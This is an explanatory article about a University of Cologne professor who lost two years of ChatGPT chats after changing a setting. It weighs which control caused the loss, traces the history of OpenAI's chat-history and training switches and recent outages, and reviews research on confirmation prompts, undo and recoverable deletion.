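# How a professor lost two years of work in ChatGPT after changing a setting

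## What did Marcel Bucher say happened?

In August 2025, Marcel Bucher, a professor of plant sciences at the University of Cologne, switched off a setting in ChatGPT and, he says, immediately lost two years of saved conversations. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, told him it could not recover them. He described the loss in a January 2026 column for the scientific journal *Nature*. The details here come from press articles that quote the column.

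Bucher comes from Switzerland and led a research group at ETH Zurich until he moved to Cologne in 2006, according to the Bucher Lab's website. He studies the physiology and genetics of partnerships between plants and microbes that benefit both. He used ChatGPT on a plan that anyone can buy.

### How ChatGPT stores a user's work

ChatGPT is a chatbot. The user types a request, or prompt, and a large language model (a program trained on a huge amount of text) produces a reply. Bucher used not the free version but ChatGPT Plus, a paid subscription that OpenAI launched on 1 February 2023 at $20 a month. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Plus* (2023) offered subscribers access at busy times, faster replies and early use of new features. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?* lists the current benefits, which also include higher usage limits, file uploads and research tools. It does not list backups, although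 Bucher later wrote that he had assumed his subscription included them.

Plus is a plan for individuals. OpenAI sells separate versions to universities and companies, and by default it does not train its models on what people type into those.

A chat is one running exchange of prompts and replies. ChatGPT lists a user's saved chats in a sidebar, and this list is the chat history. The user can open a chat from months ago, reread it and continue it. On a personal account, saved chats stay in the history until the user deletes them, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, so two years of undeleted chats can look much like an archive.

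ChatGPT also has a separate archive function. OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT* explains that archiving removes a chat from the sidebar but keeps it in the account, so an empty sidebar alone does not prove that the chats are gone.

A ChatGPT project is a folder for one task. It holds chats, uploaded files and standing instructions, such as a request to keep answers short, and ChatGPT can draw on all of these when it replies inside the folder. According to OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT*, a Plus subscriber can put up to 25 files in each project and move most older chats into it. OpenAI introduced projects in 2024, so Bucher's folders had existed for less than the two years of work he described. If they held anything from before then, he must have moved it in later.

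All of this sits on computers that OpenAI or its service providers run, in the United States and elsewhere. The web page or app on the user's own machine mostly just displays it. Even with the Mac app, uploaded files go to the cloud and not to the Mac's own disk, according to OpenAI's *How is data retained in the macOS app?* This lets a user start a draft in the office and finish it at home on another device. But once a chat disappears from OpenAI's servers, it disappears from every device, and an ordinary backup of the user's laptop probably won't contain it.

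Training is a separate use of the same chats. A company trains a model on a conversation by running the text through the model and adjusting its internal numbers so that later replies improve. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI may train on prompts, replies and files from individual accounts after taking steps to reduce the personal information in them. Users can keep new conversations out of training by turning off "Improve the model for everyone", a ChatGPT setting that is on by default in personal accounts.

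Storing and training are easy to run together, because both involve OpenAI holding a person's data. But they do different jobs. A stored chat is a document that its author can open again. A trained model is not a filing system, and a user can't ask it to hand back last spring's grant application. OpenAI can perfectly well keep a chat for its author without training on it, and in OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* the company states that turning off the training switch neither deletes nor hides saved chats, which is why it is an open question which setting Bucher changed. (These are OpenAI's present help pages. They are good evidence of how ChatGPT is meant to work now, and weaker evidence of how it behaved in August 2025.)

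### From August 2025 to January 2026

Bucher used ChatGPT every day. In the passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Professor Reports That OpenAI Deleted His Work, World Laughs in His Face*, he says he used it to write e-mails, draft course descriptions, structure grant applications, revise publications, prepare lectures and exams, and analyse students' answers. He also used it live as part of his teaching. If the two years ran up to the day of the loss, he began using it around the middle of 2023, a few months after the Plus plan came out.

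Bucher relied on the "continuity and apparent stability of the workspace" in ChatGPT. PC Gamer's *A professor lost two years of 'carefully structured academic work' in ChatGPT* quotes him as saying that ChatGPT was always available, kept the context of a conversation, and let him retrieve earlier drafts and keep working on them. He knew that language models can confidently state falsehoods, and he wrote of ChatGPT that he "never equated its reliability with factual accuracy".

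Sorin Krammer, a professor of strategy at the University of Southampton, finds this incoherent. In *Your bot of choice is not a filing cabinet* (2026), he asks why anyone who distrusts a system's core function would trust it to store their data. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because the part of ChatGPT that composes replies is distinct from the part that saves them, and a person can sensibly doubt the first and rely on the second. A word processor, for example, saves false sentences as reliably as true ones. Bucher's mistake, if he made one here, was to take two years without losing anything as a sign that he never would. He more or less concedes this with the word "apparent".

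Then, in August 2025, he "temporarily disabled" what he calls the "data consent" option to see whether he "would still have access to all of the model's functions" if he stopped giving OpenAI his data. The word "temporarily" suggests he expected to switch the option back on and find everything as he had left it.

Bucher wrote that all his chats vanished and his project folders were emptied. "No warning appeared," he wrote. "There was no undo option. Just a blank page." He did not say that the folders themselves disappeared, which helps identify the control he used.

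Bucher first thought something had gone wrong with the display. Windows Central's *ChatGPT erased two years of a professor’s work with one click* has the fullest list of what he tried next. He checked the account in several browsers, on several devices and over different networks. He also cleared the browser's cache of saved page data, reinstalled the app, and changed the setting back and forth.

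These checks make a fault on Bucher's own equipment very unlikely and point to a change on OpenAI's side. A faulty browser would have shown a blank page only in that browser, reinstalling would have fixed a damaged app, and switching networks would have fixed a bad connection. His attempt to reverse the setting is the most informative check. If the option had only hidden the chats while it was off, they should have come back when he turned it on again, but they did not. The checks cannot show whether OpenAI still held a copy that he couldn't reach.

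Bucher then wrote to OpenAI's support service. The first replies came from an AI agent. A human employee responded only after repeated enquiries, and gave the same answer. *Scientist Loses Two Years Of Work After Clicking The Wrong Button* (Felton, 2026) quotes Bucher's summary of it: "the data were permanently lost and could not be recovered".

OpenAI also gave Bucher a reason, citing "privacy by design", the principle that a product should have privacy protection built in from the start. *Privacy by design means what it says on the tin*, a blog post by the writer Doug Belshaw, reproduces a long extract from Bucher's column. In it, Bucher explains the phrase to mean that everything is deleted without a trace when a user turns off data sharing, and that no backup exists.

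The explanation of the phrase is in Bucher's words, and the press articles do not reproduce the support messages. An OpenAI employee may have told him that switching off data sharing deletes all chats, which would be an admission about how the setting worked. Or the employee may have seen an account with no chats and described what happens after any deletion, which would tell us nothing about the setting. Felton states the explanation as fact, but Bucher's paraphrase is not enough to support that.

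The press accounts give no date for Bucher's exchange with support. His column appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, about five months after the loss, under the title "When two years of academic work vanished with a single click". It was out by 22 January, the date on *Professor Loses Two Years of Academic Work After ChatGPT Data Deletion* (2026), an entry in the list of AI incidents kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. OpenAI told *Nature* that it asks users to confirm before they permanently delete a chat, that it cannot recover deleted chats, and that it recommends personal backups for professional work. Within days, people on social media were mocking the column.

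Bucher concluded that ChatGPT could not "be considered completely safe for professional use" if one click could erase years of work. For the €20 a month he paid, he had expected a warning before any irreversible deletion, a way to recover material for at least a limited time, and some form of backup. He also acknowledged that OpenAI had kept what it saw as a commitment to his privacy by deleting his information the second he asked it to. By his own account, though, he had wanted to know whether ChatGPT would still work and had not asked for anything to be deleted.

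### What he lost and what he kept

According to the summary in Slashdot's *When Two Years of Academic Work Vanished With a Single Click*, Bucher lost his prompts, the successive versions of his texts, and the contents of his project folders. He called this material "intellectual scaffolding". The folders contained chats in which he had developed grant applications, prepared teaching materials, refined publication drafts and designed exam analyses.

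"Scaffolding" is a good word for what a finished document leaves out. If an applicant takes a grant application through fifteen rounds in a chat, the final text contains only what he settled on. The chat also contains the paragraph he cut in round six, the objection that made him cut it, and the prompt that finally produced a usable summary. If he wants to rework the proposal for another funder next year, he can reopen the chat and continue from there. With only the final text, he has to explain everything to ChatGPT again.

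Bucher wrote that he had "saved partial copies of some conversations and materials", but that "large parts" of the work were permanently lost. Krammer's description of ChatGPT as the "sole repository" of the two years' work is therefore too strong. The press accounts don't show how much he saved or lost, how many chats and projects there were, or which applications and drafts he could reconstruct from his copies.

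More of the work probably survived than the partial copies, but this is inference because Bucher does not give an inventory. E-mails he drafted in ChatGPT and then sent should still be in his mailbox. Funders should have any applications he submitted, and journals should have any manuscripts. Files he uploaded to a project would normally still be on the computer they came from. The work hit worst would be anything that existed only in the chats, such as half-written applications, lectures in preparation, and revisions he had not yet copied into a document.

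Several headlines overstated the loss. Tangermann's, *Scientist Horrified as ChatGPT Deletes All His Research*, did so the most. Felton's article opens with "two years' worth of research", and Windows Central also used "research" in its subheading before correctly listing grant applications, teaching materials and publication drafts. Bucher's title uses the broader term "academic work", which is more accurate because much of what he lost was for teaching and administration.

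The word "research" has some basis, because writing grant applications and revising papers is part of doing research, and losing drafts can set a project back. But most readers who hear that a plant scientist lost his research will picture experimental results, such as measurements, genetic data or laboratory notebooks. The quoted passages mention nothing of that sort. The Bucher Lab's work includes curating seeds and genotyping plants (reading out which gene variants they carry), but Bucher does not suggest that he kept records of this work in a chatbot or that any experiment was lost with his chats.

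The headlines can also give the false impression that ChatGPT had been doing Bucher's research for him and that he had lost its output. Despite the title of his article, Tangermann explicitly rejects the worst form of this, writing that he found "zero evidence" that Bucher had tried to publish dubious AI-generated research or to pass off AI-written material on his students.

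## Which setting could have erased the chats?

OpenAI's help pages don't describe a ChatGPT control called "data consent", the term Bucher used. The most likely candidate is the training switch. Bucher wanted to know what would still work if he stopped giving OpenAI his data, and refusing training is the closest option in ChatGPT's settings. OpenAI's help page *What if I want to keep my history on* uses a similar phrase, "data sharing", for what the switch controls. Bucher may have been paraphrasing, or translating from a German menu.

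But OpenAI says the training switch does not delete saved chats. Either he pressed something other than the switch he had in mind, or the switch deleted the chats despite what OpenAI says, or they vanished for an unrelated reason at about the same time. ChatGPT did once tie saved chats to training, for a year, and OpenAI's documentation still contains traces of that arrangement.

### How OpenAI separated chat history from training

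In April 2023 OpenAI let users turn off chat history. Conversations started with history off would not be used for training or appear in the sidebar, and OpenAI would keep them for 30 days to check for abuse before permanently deleting them. A single switch, labeled "Chat history & training", controlled both, so anyone who used it to refuse training also gave up saved chats.

The rule covered only conversations that began after the change, which was easy to miss. techyes' *Openai chatgpt chat history data*, a page that reproduces a report by the technology site The Verge, first says that OpenAI won't save "your previous conversations" once the setting is off. It adds only later that the setting does not apply to existing conversations. A reader who stopped after the first statement would have thought that turning the setting off deleted them.

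Turning off chat history made older chats inaccessible. The technology site Beebom complained in *There’s a Secret Way to Opt-Out of ChatGPT Model Training!* that opting out took away access to past conversations. They seem to have come back when the user turned history on again. OpenAI still advises people whose history looks empty to make sure that the "Chat history & training" toggle is on, and this advice would be useless if turning it off had destroyed the chats. Only the conversations held while history was off disappeared permanently. The Decoder's *ChatGPT adds training data opt-out and becomes more business-friendly* warned about this when the switch came out. OpenAI's *If I disable history, what happens when the conversation closes?*, a help page that was still online in 2026, confirms that such a conversation "cannot be recovered".

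Even the old switch does not match Bucher's account. It would have hidden his two years of chats only until he reversed it, but his chats did not come back.

Users could also refuse training through OpenAI's privacy portal, a website for requests about personal data. Its "do not train on my content" form did not affect chat history. Beebom tried the form, and OpenAI processed the request within a minute or two. OpenAI's e-mail called the request "forward looking", so it covered future chats. Few people probably found the portal, because nothing in ChatGPT's menus pointed to it. In BGR's *ChatGPT Got A Big Privacy Upgrade*, a writer who had already opted out by asking OpenAI directly recalls having to search for the option.

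OpenAI separated chat history from the training setting on 30 April 2024, announcing on X that users could now access their history whether or not they had opted into training. TestingCatalog, a site that tracks new AI features, reproduces the dated post, and a Japanese news report, Impress Watch's *ChatGPT、学習「オフ」でもチャット履歴を利用可能に* (2024), gives the same date. The new switch was called "Improve the model for everyone", which ChatGPT still has. It came to the web version first, with the phone apps to follow. To keep a conversation out of the history, users now had a separate mode, Temporary Chat.

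OpenAI made no formal announcement beyond the post, and BGR's writer admits to nearly missing it. Many users probably missed it and went on believing that they would lose their history if they opted out of training. One Slashdot commenter remembers text beside the button to the effect that opting out "disables your chat history and deletes stored chats". Disabling chat history fits the old switch, but deleting stored chats goes further than anything in OpenAI's announcement of it, and the commenter was quoting from memory.

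OpenAI separated the two functions about fifteen months before Bucher's loss, so by August 2025 the training switch should have had no effect on his history. The surviving wording closest to that date is in OpenAI's *Data Controls FAQ*, which a third-party website copied in December 2025, about two months after OpenAI had last updated the page. According to this version, chats will "still show up in your history" after a user turns off training, and the user can change the setting at any time. That wording is probably a couple of months too late to be direct evidence. But Beebom's *OpenAI Finally Relents; You Can Disable Model Training in ChatGPT* had described the same behaviour in 2024, and there is no sign that OpenAI recombined the two functions in between.

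Brigham Young University's undated guide for staff and students, *ChatGPT*, comes close to answering the question Bucher set out to test. It says that disabling training will not change the experience of using ChatGPT and that the chat history will remain available.

By late 2026 OpenAI had made the promise more explicit, stating that archived chats stay archived and project chats stay in their projects. But it had not removed its older guidance. OpenAI's *What are the Data Controls settings?* still tells users that these settings let them turn off chat history, and on its current page about deleting chats, OpenAI still advises them to check the "Chat history & training" toggle. Someone who searched the help site in a hurry could find support for the idea that one setting controls both history and training.

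### What happened when Notebookcheck tried it

In January 2026, shortly after Bucher's column appeared, Marc Herter of the technology site Notebookcheck tested the settings. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT* reports that when he turned off data sharing for training, his existing chats remained untouched and accessible. When he then chose the option to delete all chats, ChatGPT displayed an explicit warning and required him to confirm.

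This is the only hands-on test among the press accounts, and it supports OpenAI on both points. But Herter ran it about five months after the loss, and he notes that OpenAI might have changed the interface or added safeguards since August. If so, he tested a different version from the one Bucher used.

Herter also doesn't say whether he tested the website or the phone app, or whether he had any chats in projects. And one successful test rules out only a fault that happens every time. If the switch damaged one account in a hundred thousand, Herter would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong. But he did show that the training switch doesn't normally erase chats, at least since January 2026.

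### Did the switch erase chats by design?

Several press accounts say the opposite. VICE's *Scientist Loses Years of Work After Tweaking ChatGPT Settings* calls the deletion a feature and says that ending data sharing erases the chat history by design. PC Gamer more cautiously describes the loss as OpenAI's privacy policies "seemingly working as intended".

The claim comes from Bucher's paraphrase of OpenAI's "privacy by design" explanation, in the extract that Belshaw reproduces. VICE offers no other source for it, and its article is unreliable on related details. It says the project folders disappeared, but Bucher wrote that they were emptied. It also says the model stopped working once he disabled data sharing, which he does not say in the quoted passages.

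This directly contradicts OpenAI's help page, which is almost certainly right about how the setting normally works. In 2024, Beebom strongly recommended that its readers turn training off. If doing so erased every saved chat by design, Herter and anyone who took that advice would have lost their history.

If support did tell Bucher that refusing data sharing deletes chats, it may have got the rule wrong. The first replies came from an AI agent, which could easily have confused the old switch with the new one if it drew on OpenAI's outdated help pages. Or Bucher may have misread an explanation of why nobody could restore the chats. In its statement to *Nature*, which Windows Central reproduces, OpenAI links privacy only to its inability to recover deleted content and does not mention data sharing.

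### Testing the explanations

If the switch does not normally erase chats, something else must explain what Bucher saw. The table compares the main possible explanations with what he reported. The "Archive all" and "Delete all" buttons in ChatGPT's settings apply to every chat at once.

| Explanation | All chats gone, project folders emptied | Account still usable | No warning seen | Switching back did nothing |
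|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account deletion | Partly: the folders should go too | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits |
| Another account or workspace | Partly: his own folders should not be there | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| "Archive all" | Fits | Fits | Unclear | Fits |
| "Delete all" | Fits | Fits | Fits only if he missed the warning or ChatGPT showed none | Fits |
| Fault in the training switch | Fits if the fault reached projects | Fits | Fits | Fits if the fault deleted chats and did not just hide them |

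Account deletion is the easiest to dismiss. According to OpenAI's *How to delete your account*, a user who deletes an account inside ChatGPT must type its e-mail address and the word "DELETE" before the final button works. A user who requests deletion through the privacy portal must verify an e-mail address or phone number. Either way, the user loses access, the Plus subscription ends, and OpenAI will not reactivate the account, but Bucher could still open ChatGPT and change its settings. The portal's other form, which asks OpenAI not to train on the user's content, would have left both his account and his chats in place.

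A mix-up between accounts or workspaces would at least explain the blank page. A workspace is a separate area of ChatGPT, such as a personal one or one that an employer runs, and each has its own chats. Someone who opens the wrong workspace can find an empty history while their chats are still in the other. OpenAI also warns that when a user merges a personal workspace into one on a business plan, the personal workspace disappears and the chats can take about 24 hours to show up in the new one. A user reported losing all conversations in this kind of move in *Migrating from Plus to Team*, a thread on OpenAI's forum.

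However, nothing in the press reports suggests that Bucher had a second account or had joined a business plan. He also still saw his project folders, though they were empty, and a different workspace would presumably have shown its own projects or none. He had checked on several devices too, which would usually expose a mix-up unless he made the same mistake on each.

The "Archive all" button deserves more attention than the press gave it. Both bulk buttons are on the Data controls page of ChatGPT's settings, alongside the training switch, and OpenAI notes that both also affect chats in projects. Archiving a single chat needs no confirmation. If archiving everything didn't need one either in August 2025 (this isn't clear from the help page), one accidental click could have emptied the sidebar and the projects. Changing the training switch back would not have brought the chats back, because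 archiving is separate from the training setting.

If this explanation is right, the chats were never lost. They were in the list of archived chats, which opens from the same settings page, and a data export would have included them. The press accounts do not mention whether Bucher looked there. The main objection is that OpenAI's support told him the data was gone for good. The archive is an obvious place to look when an entire history disappears, and it is on OpenAI's own checklist for missing chats, so support staff would have had to overlook it through several exchanges with a paying customer. Such oversights do happen in customer support, but this one is a lot to assume.

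"Delete all" would explain the loss without that assumption. It removes every chat, including those in projects, and changing the training switch back doesn't restore them. This explanation also fits what support told him.

The option to delete all chats was also near the training switch. Which?, the British consumer organisation, says phone users will find "Clear chat history" on the same page as the switch, and *ChatGPT*, a guide from the campaign group Privacy International, also puts the delete option in the Data Controls menu. *How to Delete ChatGPT History (2025 Update)*, a web guide without much authority, was online in July 2025, closest to the time of the loss. It lists "Clear all history" immediately before the training switch in the iPhone app. It isn't clear from the press accounts whether Bucher changed the setting on a phone, but he had the app on some device, because he later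 reinstalled it.

Bucher wrote that he had "temporarily disabled" an option, which describes a switch he could turn back on, not a delete button. He must therefore have either used the switch and then the delete button soon after, remembering only the switch, or pressed the delete button thinking it was the switch.

The second difficulty is that Herter saw a warning and Bucher reported none. Bucher could have dismissed a confirmation prompt (a message that asks for approval first) without taking it in, as people often do, and then honestly reported that none had appeared. The version he used may also have had no prompt for deleting everything at once. OpenAI's statement to *Nature* refers to deleting "a chat", and Herter's test shows only what ChatGPT did in January.

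### Missing chats in the summer of 2025

A software fault could explain the loss without Bucher having clicked a setting and forgotten it, and ChatGPT had many faults at the time. On 30 July 2025 OpenAI reported that conversations had gone missing from the web sidebar for some users. *Outage in OpenAI* (2025), a page from the status-monitoring service IsDown, records it as a minor incident of about five hours. One affected user opened the forum thread *ChatGPT has deleted all chats from late November 2024 onward* after more than eight months of chats vanished in a morning. Others found that they could still open the missing chats through search, and one still had the full list on a phone. A user later wrote that the problem seemed to be over.

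More reports followed in August. In *ChatGPT removed most of my chats*, a user found only the last seven days of chats in the sidebar but could "revive" older ones by searching for key words. TechIssuesToday collected complaints from the days after OpenAI launched GPT-5 that chats had vanished from both the history and projects. One person could see only the newest ten or eleven.

Another thread, *ChatGPT chat history disappears*, is closer to Bucher's case. A user who had created ten projects and begun sorting chats into them lost the history on the web, in the desktop app and on the phone. In an earlier case, described in *Did OpenAI Remove 'Projects'?*, a user could no longer see any projects in the browser but could still find them in the iPhone app.

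Most of these people had a display problem, and their chats still existed. However, *Critical Bug Report* claimed that whole conversations were disappearing from OpenAI's servers after an update on 18 August. During an outage on 3 September, TechRadar's *ChatGPT outage live* (2025) relayed a Reddit user's complaint that every response in every chat and project had gone. OpenAI did not confirm either claim in these accounts. It has acknowledged a fault that affected other stored data, namely ChatGPT's memories (the notes it keeps about a user between chats), and said in the status updates that it had recovered only some of them so far.

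This evidence makes it plausible that a fault emptied Bucher's history and projects in the same month, but it is weaker evidence that the training switch caused it. None of these users blames the switch. Their chats also tended to reappear, in a search or after a few hours, while Bucher still considered his lost when he wrote about them months later.

A coincidental fault in the sidebar could explain why the list of chats went missing for a while, but not why support could not find the chats at all. If ChatGPT reloaded the list when Bucher changed the setting, he would have noticed an existing fault at that moment and naturally blamed the setting.

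For the switch itself to have erased the chats, ChatGPT would have had to treat opting out of training as a request to delete them. Chat history and training shared one control until 2024, and OpenAI promised to carry over the choices of people who had already opted out, so some old link between the two might have remained in the software. This is a guess, since only OpenAI can inspect the code. The lack of similar reports from other users counts against it, because a great many people must have turned the switch off. However, a fault that required a rare combination of account age, projects and settings might have escaped notice.

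The "Delete all" button and a fault in the training switch fit Bucher's account best, and the button is somewhat more likely. The button exists, does exactly what he described, and sits close to the switch he probably meant to use, but this explanation requires that he missed a warning or never received one. A fault fits his memory of what he did better, but there is no independent evidence that it happened. Neither explanation is established. OpenAI's records might settle the question if they show whether one of his devices sent a request to delete all chats that day, but the press accounts quote nothing from them.

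## Did ChatGPT warn him, and what would a good warning look like?

Bucher and OpenAI can both be right about the warning because they describe different actions. Bucher wrote that "No warning appeared" when he switched off the "data consent" option. OpenAI replied that it asks users to confirm before they permanently delete a chat. People who change a setting don't think they are deleting anything, and OpenAI did not claim to warn them about settings.

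### What OpenAI's reply covers

Windows Central reproduces the full statement that OpenAI gave *Nature*. The company mentioned the prompt and recommended backups. It also wrote that nobody can recover deleted content through ChatGPT's interface, its APIs (which other software uses to connect to OpenAI's systems) or support, citing "privacy best practices and legal requirements around user data".

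Tangermann takes this as a challenge to Bucher's claim. OpenAI may have meant it that way, but the company did not say that Bucher saw or clicked a prompt. A log showing that he had confirmed a deletion would have been a much better answer. Perhaps OpenAI never looked for such a log, or did not want to discuss a customer's account in a journal.

If a fault erased the chats, there was probably no prompt, and Bucher's and OpenAI's statements are both true. If Bucher pressed "Delete all", the answer depends on whether that button had a prompt in August 2025. If it didn't, he is right, and OpenAI's statement is accurate about deleting single chats but omits deleting all of them at once.

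OpenAI's help page on deleting chats includes a confirmation step in its instructions for deleting one chat but doesn't mention one for deleting all chats. The warning in Notebookcheck's test came too late to show whether ChatGPT had warned the professor.

A dated screen recording from August 2025, or OpenAI's code from that month, would show whether clicking the button brought up a prompt. If it did, and OpenAI's records show a request from Bucher's account to delete everything, the prompt almost certainly appeared on his screen. Neither side appears to have published any of this evidence.

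Even if a prompt did appear, it matters whether it was any good, because people click through prompts all the time.

### How software guards against a wrong click

The most familiar safeguard is the confirmation prompt, a message such as "Are you sure?" with buttons to go ahead or cancel. Besides deletion, Smashing Magazine's *How To Manage Dangerous Actions In User Interfaces* (2024) lists sending an e-mail, placing an order and making a bank transfer among the actions that may need one.

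A stricter version makes the user type something. In the online game Guild Wars, players have to type a character's name to delete it. OpenAI guards account deletion in the same way.

Software can also make an action undoable by waiting before it acts. Matuschak's *Prefer undo to confirmation steps* gives the example of Gmail, which holds an outgoing e-mail for several seconds so that the sender can cancel it. To the sender, this feels like reversing the action, although Gmail has not sent the e-mail yet.

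True undo reverses an action that has already happened. For deletion, programmers often provide it through a soft delete. When the user deletes a chat, the program marks its database record as deleted and stops displaying it. If the user changes his mind within a set time, the program removes the mark. Otherwise, a later clean-up erases the record permanently. To the user, this looks much like a computer's recycle bin.

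Prompts and typed words are meant to prevent the mistake, but many designers prefer delays, undo and soft deletes because they make it easy to repair. In *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*, published in A List Apart, the designer Aza Raskin argues that people who have clicked "OK" hundreds of times no longer make a decision when the question appears. They close a window and click "OK" in a single movement, out of habit. He thinks a louder warning only makes them want to get rid of it faster, and that typing a name doesn't help either, because users concentrate on the typing and forget to ask whether they want to lose their work.

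Raskin writes that Google Calendar at the time offered a warning but no undo. He sometimes deleted the wrong event and then could not tell which one he had lost. A bin would have let him see what he had deleted. Bucher, facing a blank page, would have had the same trouble working out what was missing.

Platt is harsher still in *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine*, calling confirmation "completely ineffective" and challenging readers to remember one occasion when such a box saved them. That goes too far, because people rarely remember small errors they caught in time, and a prompt that stops one disaster in fifty may still be worth having if undo is impossible.

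Microsoft's more moderate guidance for Windows developers recommends keeping prompts for cases that really need them. It notes that Windows usually doesn't ask before deleting a file because the user can get it back from the Recycle Bin. It also recommends placing destructive commands away from other commands. By that standard, ChatGPT's settings are badly arranged, because "Delete all" is on the same page as the training switch.

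Raskin's readers raised several difficulties with undo in the comments. It takes storage and programming time, it can conflict with privacy, and in a shared document someone else may have written new text where the deleted passage used to be. Another reader answered the privacy objection by saying that the program can tell the user how long the deletion stays reversible. A reader whose phone had just erased a contact, with no warning and no undo, said that even a warning is better than nothing. Bucher says he also had neither when he lost two years of work.

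### How often people miss a prompt

Raskin argued from experience, but researchers have tested how people treat prompts they have seen many times. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, paid people 50 cents to answer the same on-screen message as often as they could in five minutes, and 872 finished the task. At first only the "yes" button worked, and a line in the message counted how many times they had answered. After about two and a half minutes, in most versions, the line changed without notice and told them to press "no" to finish early.

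Of the people who saw a plain message, 14% pressed "no" the first time. Bright yellow-on-black lettering raised this only to 15%. When people had to wait while a highlight moved towards the line, 59% caught the change, and when they had to retype the line before pressing "yes", about 74% did.

This counts against Raskin's view that a warning people can't ignore is little better than an ordinary one. But what people type matters. These participants had to copy the line that contained the new information, whereas a user who types "DELETE" copies the same word every time and learns nothing about what he is about to lose. Typing the number of chats he is about to delete would probably work better.

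The experiment was artificial, and nobody stood to lose any work. The researchers warn that people annoyed by the slower versions may have wanted to escape them, which would exaggerate the benefit. Even so, about a quarter of those in the retyping group copied out the instruction to press "no" and then pressed "yes".

People can also learn to ignore a prompt they have never seen. For the 2019 paper *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues had 600 people sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons on what looked like live websites. After each picture, a small routine notice showed their score, and they had to dismiss it to continue. Some participants saw a security warning after their first picture, before any of these notices, while others saw it after dismissing 14 of them.

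One warning asked for permission to use the person's location and looked much like the routine notice. After the 14 notices, the odds that people would click through it were 2.6 times as high, a rise from about 25% of people to about 46% in the researchers' model. People were no more likely to click through two other messages that looked quite different from the notice. To check that participants weren't just getting tired, the researchers showed some of them a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. These participants responded to the duck no faster after 14 notices than at the start.

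A ChatGPT user who deletes old chats every week could learn the same habit. If the prompt for deleting 600 chats looks like the prompt for deleting one, he will already be used to dismissing it. Small changes in a warning's appearance can help. BYU Marriott's *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), which summarises earlier work by some of the same researchers, reports that people heeded warnings 20 percent more of the time when the appearance varied slightly.

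The habit also appears outside laboratories. In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell varied the wording of a real consent message shown to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite requests and buttons that stressed the user's free choice made people less likely to agree. The researchers argue that this is because software licence agreements have trained people to accept anything that resembles one.

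None of these studies involved a chatbot's delete button, and they can't show what Bucher did. But they make it easy to believe that a careful person could dismiss a prompt and sincerely remember never seeing one.

They also suggest that a better prompt would appear only before a loss that the user can't reverse, and would look different from everyday messages. It would state how much would be lost, and its buttons would read "Delete 640 chats" and "Keep my chats", because people can easily click "OK" without reading the message. If the training switch doesn't delete chats, a warning there would only give people one more message to ignore. A short line beside the switch saying that saved chats will stay would be more useful.

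### One mistaken click under three designs

A user with 640 chats, 90 of them in projects, might want to stop OpenAI from training on his conversations but press "Delete all" by mistake.

| Design | What happens | What he can recover | What privacy he gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate deletion | All 640 chats disappear | Only what he saved elsewhere | None |
| Prompt: "Permanently delete 640 chats, including 90 in projects?" | Nothing, until he confirms | Everything if he cancels; only what he saved elsewhere if he confirms | None |
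| 30-day bin | The chats leave his history and move to the bin | Everything, for 30 days | Anyone who gets into his account can read the chats until the bin is empty |

It matters that the prompt gives the number of chats. "Are you sure?" could just as well be about a change of privacy setting, so a user who has pressed the wrong button will probably answer yes. Seeing "640 chats" could have alerted the professor that he was about to do something other than change a setting.

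Still, suppose 1,000 people make this mistake and the prompt stops 900 of them, a far better result than any Bravo-Lillo and colleagues measured. The other 100 lose everything. With the bin, everyone who notices within 30 days can get their work back. That would have included Bucher, who noticed at once.

The bin would reduce privacy, which is a serious problem for some people. Someone who deletes chats about an illness, or about leaving a violent partner, may need them out of the account immediately. A "delete now" button would let them do that. *Feature Request*, a 2026 post on OpenAI's forum, proposes this combination, with a 30-day bin, an undo message that stays up for 10 to 30 seconds, and permanent deletion for anyone who wants it. A reply called the bin and undo "useful feedback" to pass on to the product team, gave no timeline, and recommended archiving in the meantime.

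Archiving is a poor substitute because it only helps people who choose it in advance. But it does follow Raskin's principle, because it needs no prompt and the user can easily reverse it.

A bin need not make OpenAI keep data for longer either, because the company already allows itself up to 30 days to erase most deleted chats. The difference is that the user, and anyone else with access to his account, could still open them. OpenAI's appeal to privacy is therefore a better argument for offering immediate deletion than for offering nothing else. (Whether the law requires more is a separate matter.)

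Some users object to recoverable deletion when nobody has told them about it. In *Google AI Studio’s “Delete” button is misleading*, a post on Google's developer forum, Bitu79 complains that a chat deleted from AI Studio was still recoverable after the trash in Google Drive had also been emptied. Bucher would have been delighted to be able to recover his chats. Clear labels would help both users, with "Move to bin" on one button and "Delete permanently" on the other.

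### The "Make this chat discoverable" checkbox

ChatGPT users had misread another privacy control that same summer. When a user created a public link to a chat, ChatGPT showed an unticked checkbox labelled "Make this chat discoverable". It explained in smaller text underneath that this allowed the chat to appear in web searches. MediaPost's *OpenAI Flips Switch After Google Indexes Private Chats In Search* quotes Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, as saying that users had to pick a chat to share and then tick the box.

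Google nonetheless indexed more than 4,500 shared conversations, some of them highly personal, according to Fortune (2025). *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* (Morris, 2025) reports that OpenAI at first defended the label as "sufficiently clear". Around the start of August, OpenAI removed the option, which Stuckey conceded gave people too many chances to share things by accident.

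Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog*, thinks the confusion was reasonable, though many commentators could not see how anyone had misunderstood. "Discoverable" is jargon. To understand the smaller text, a user has to know that "web searches" means Google and its rivals, not the search box inside ChatGPT, and that a link can be open to anyone who has it without being listed anywhere. Many people tick such boxes without reading them. Hardly anyone wants a private conversation to appear on Google, so a user might sensibly assume the option meant something else.

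The 4,500 chats don't show how many people misread the box, since some may have wanted others to read their chats. But OpenAI concluded that too many people would get it wrong, even though the feature was optional and its label was fairly accurate.

The checkbox case is only partly similar to Bucher's. The checkbox worked as labeled, whereas the option Bucher describes did something that OpenAI says the training switch does not do. The checkbox case mainly supports the possibility that he pressed the wrong control, because it shows that a correct label can still mislead an ordinary user about what will happen.

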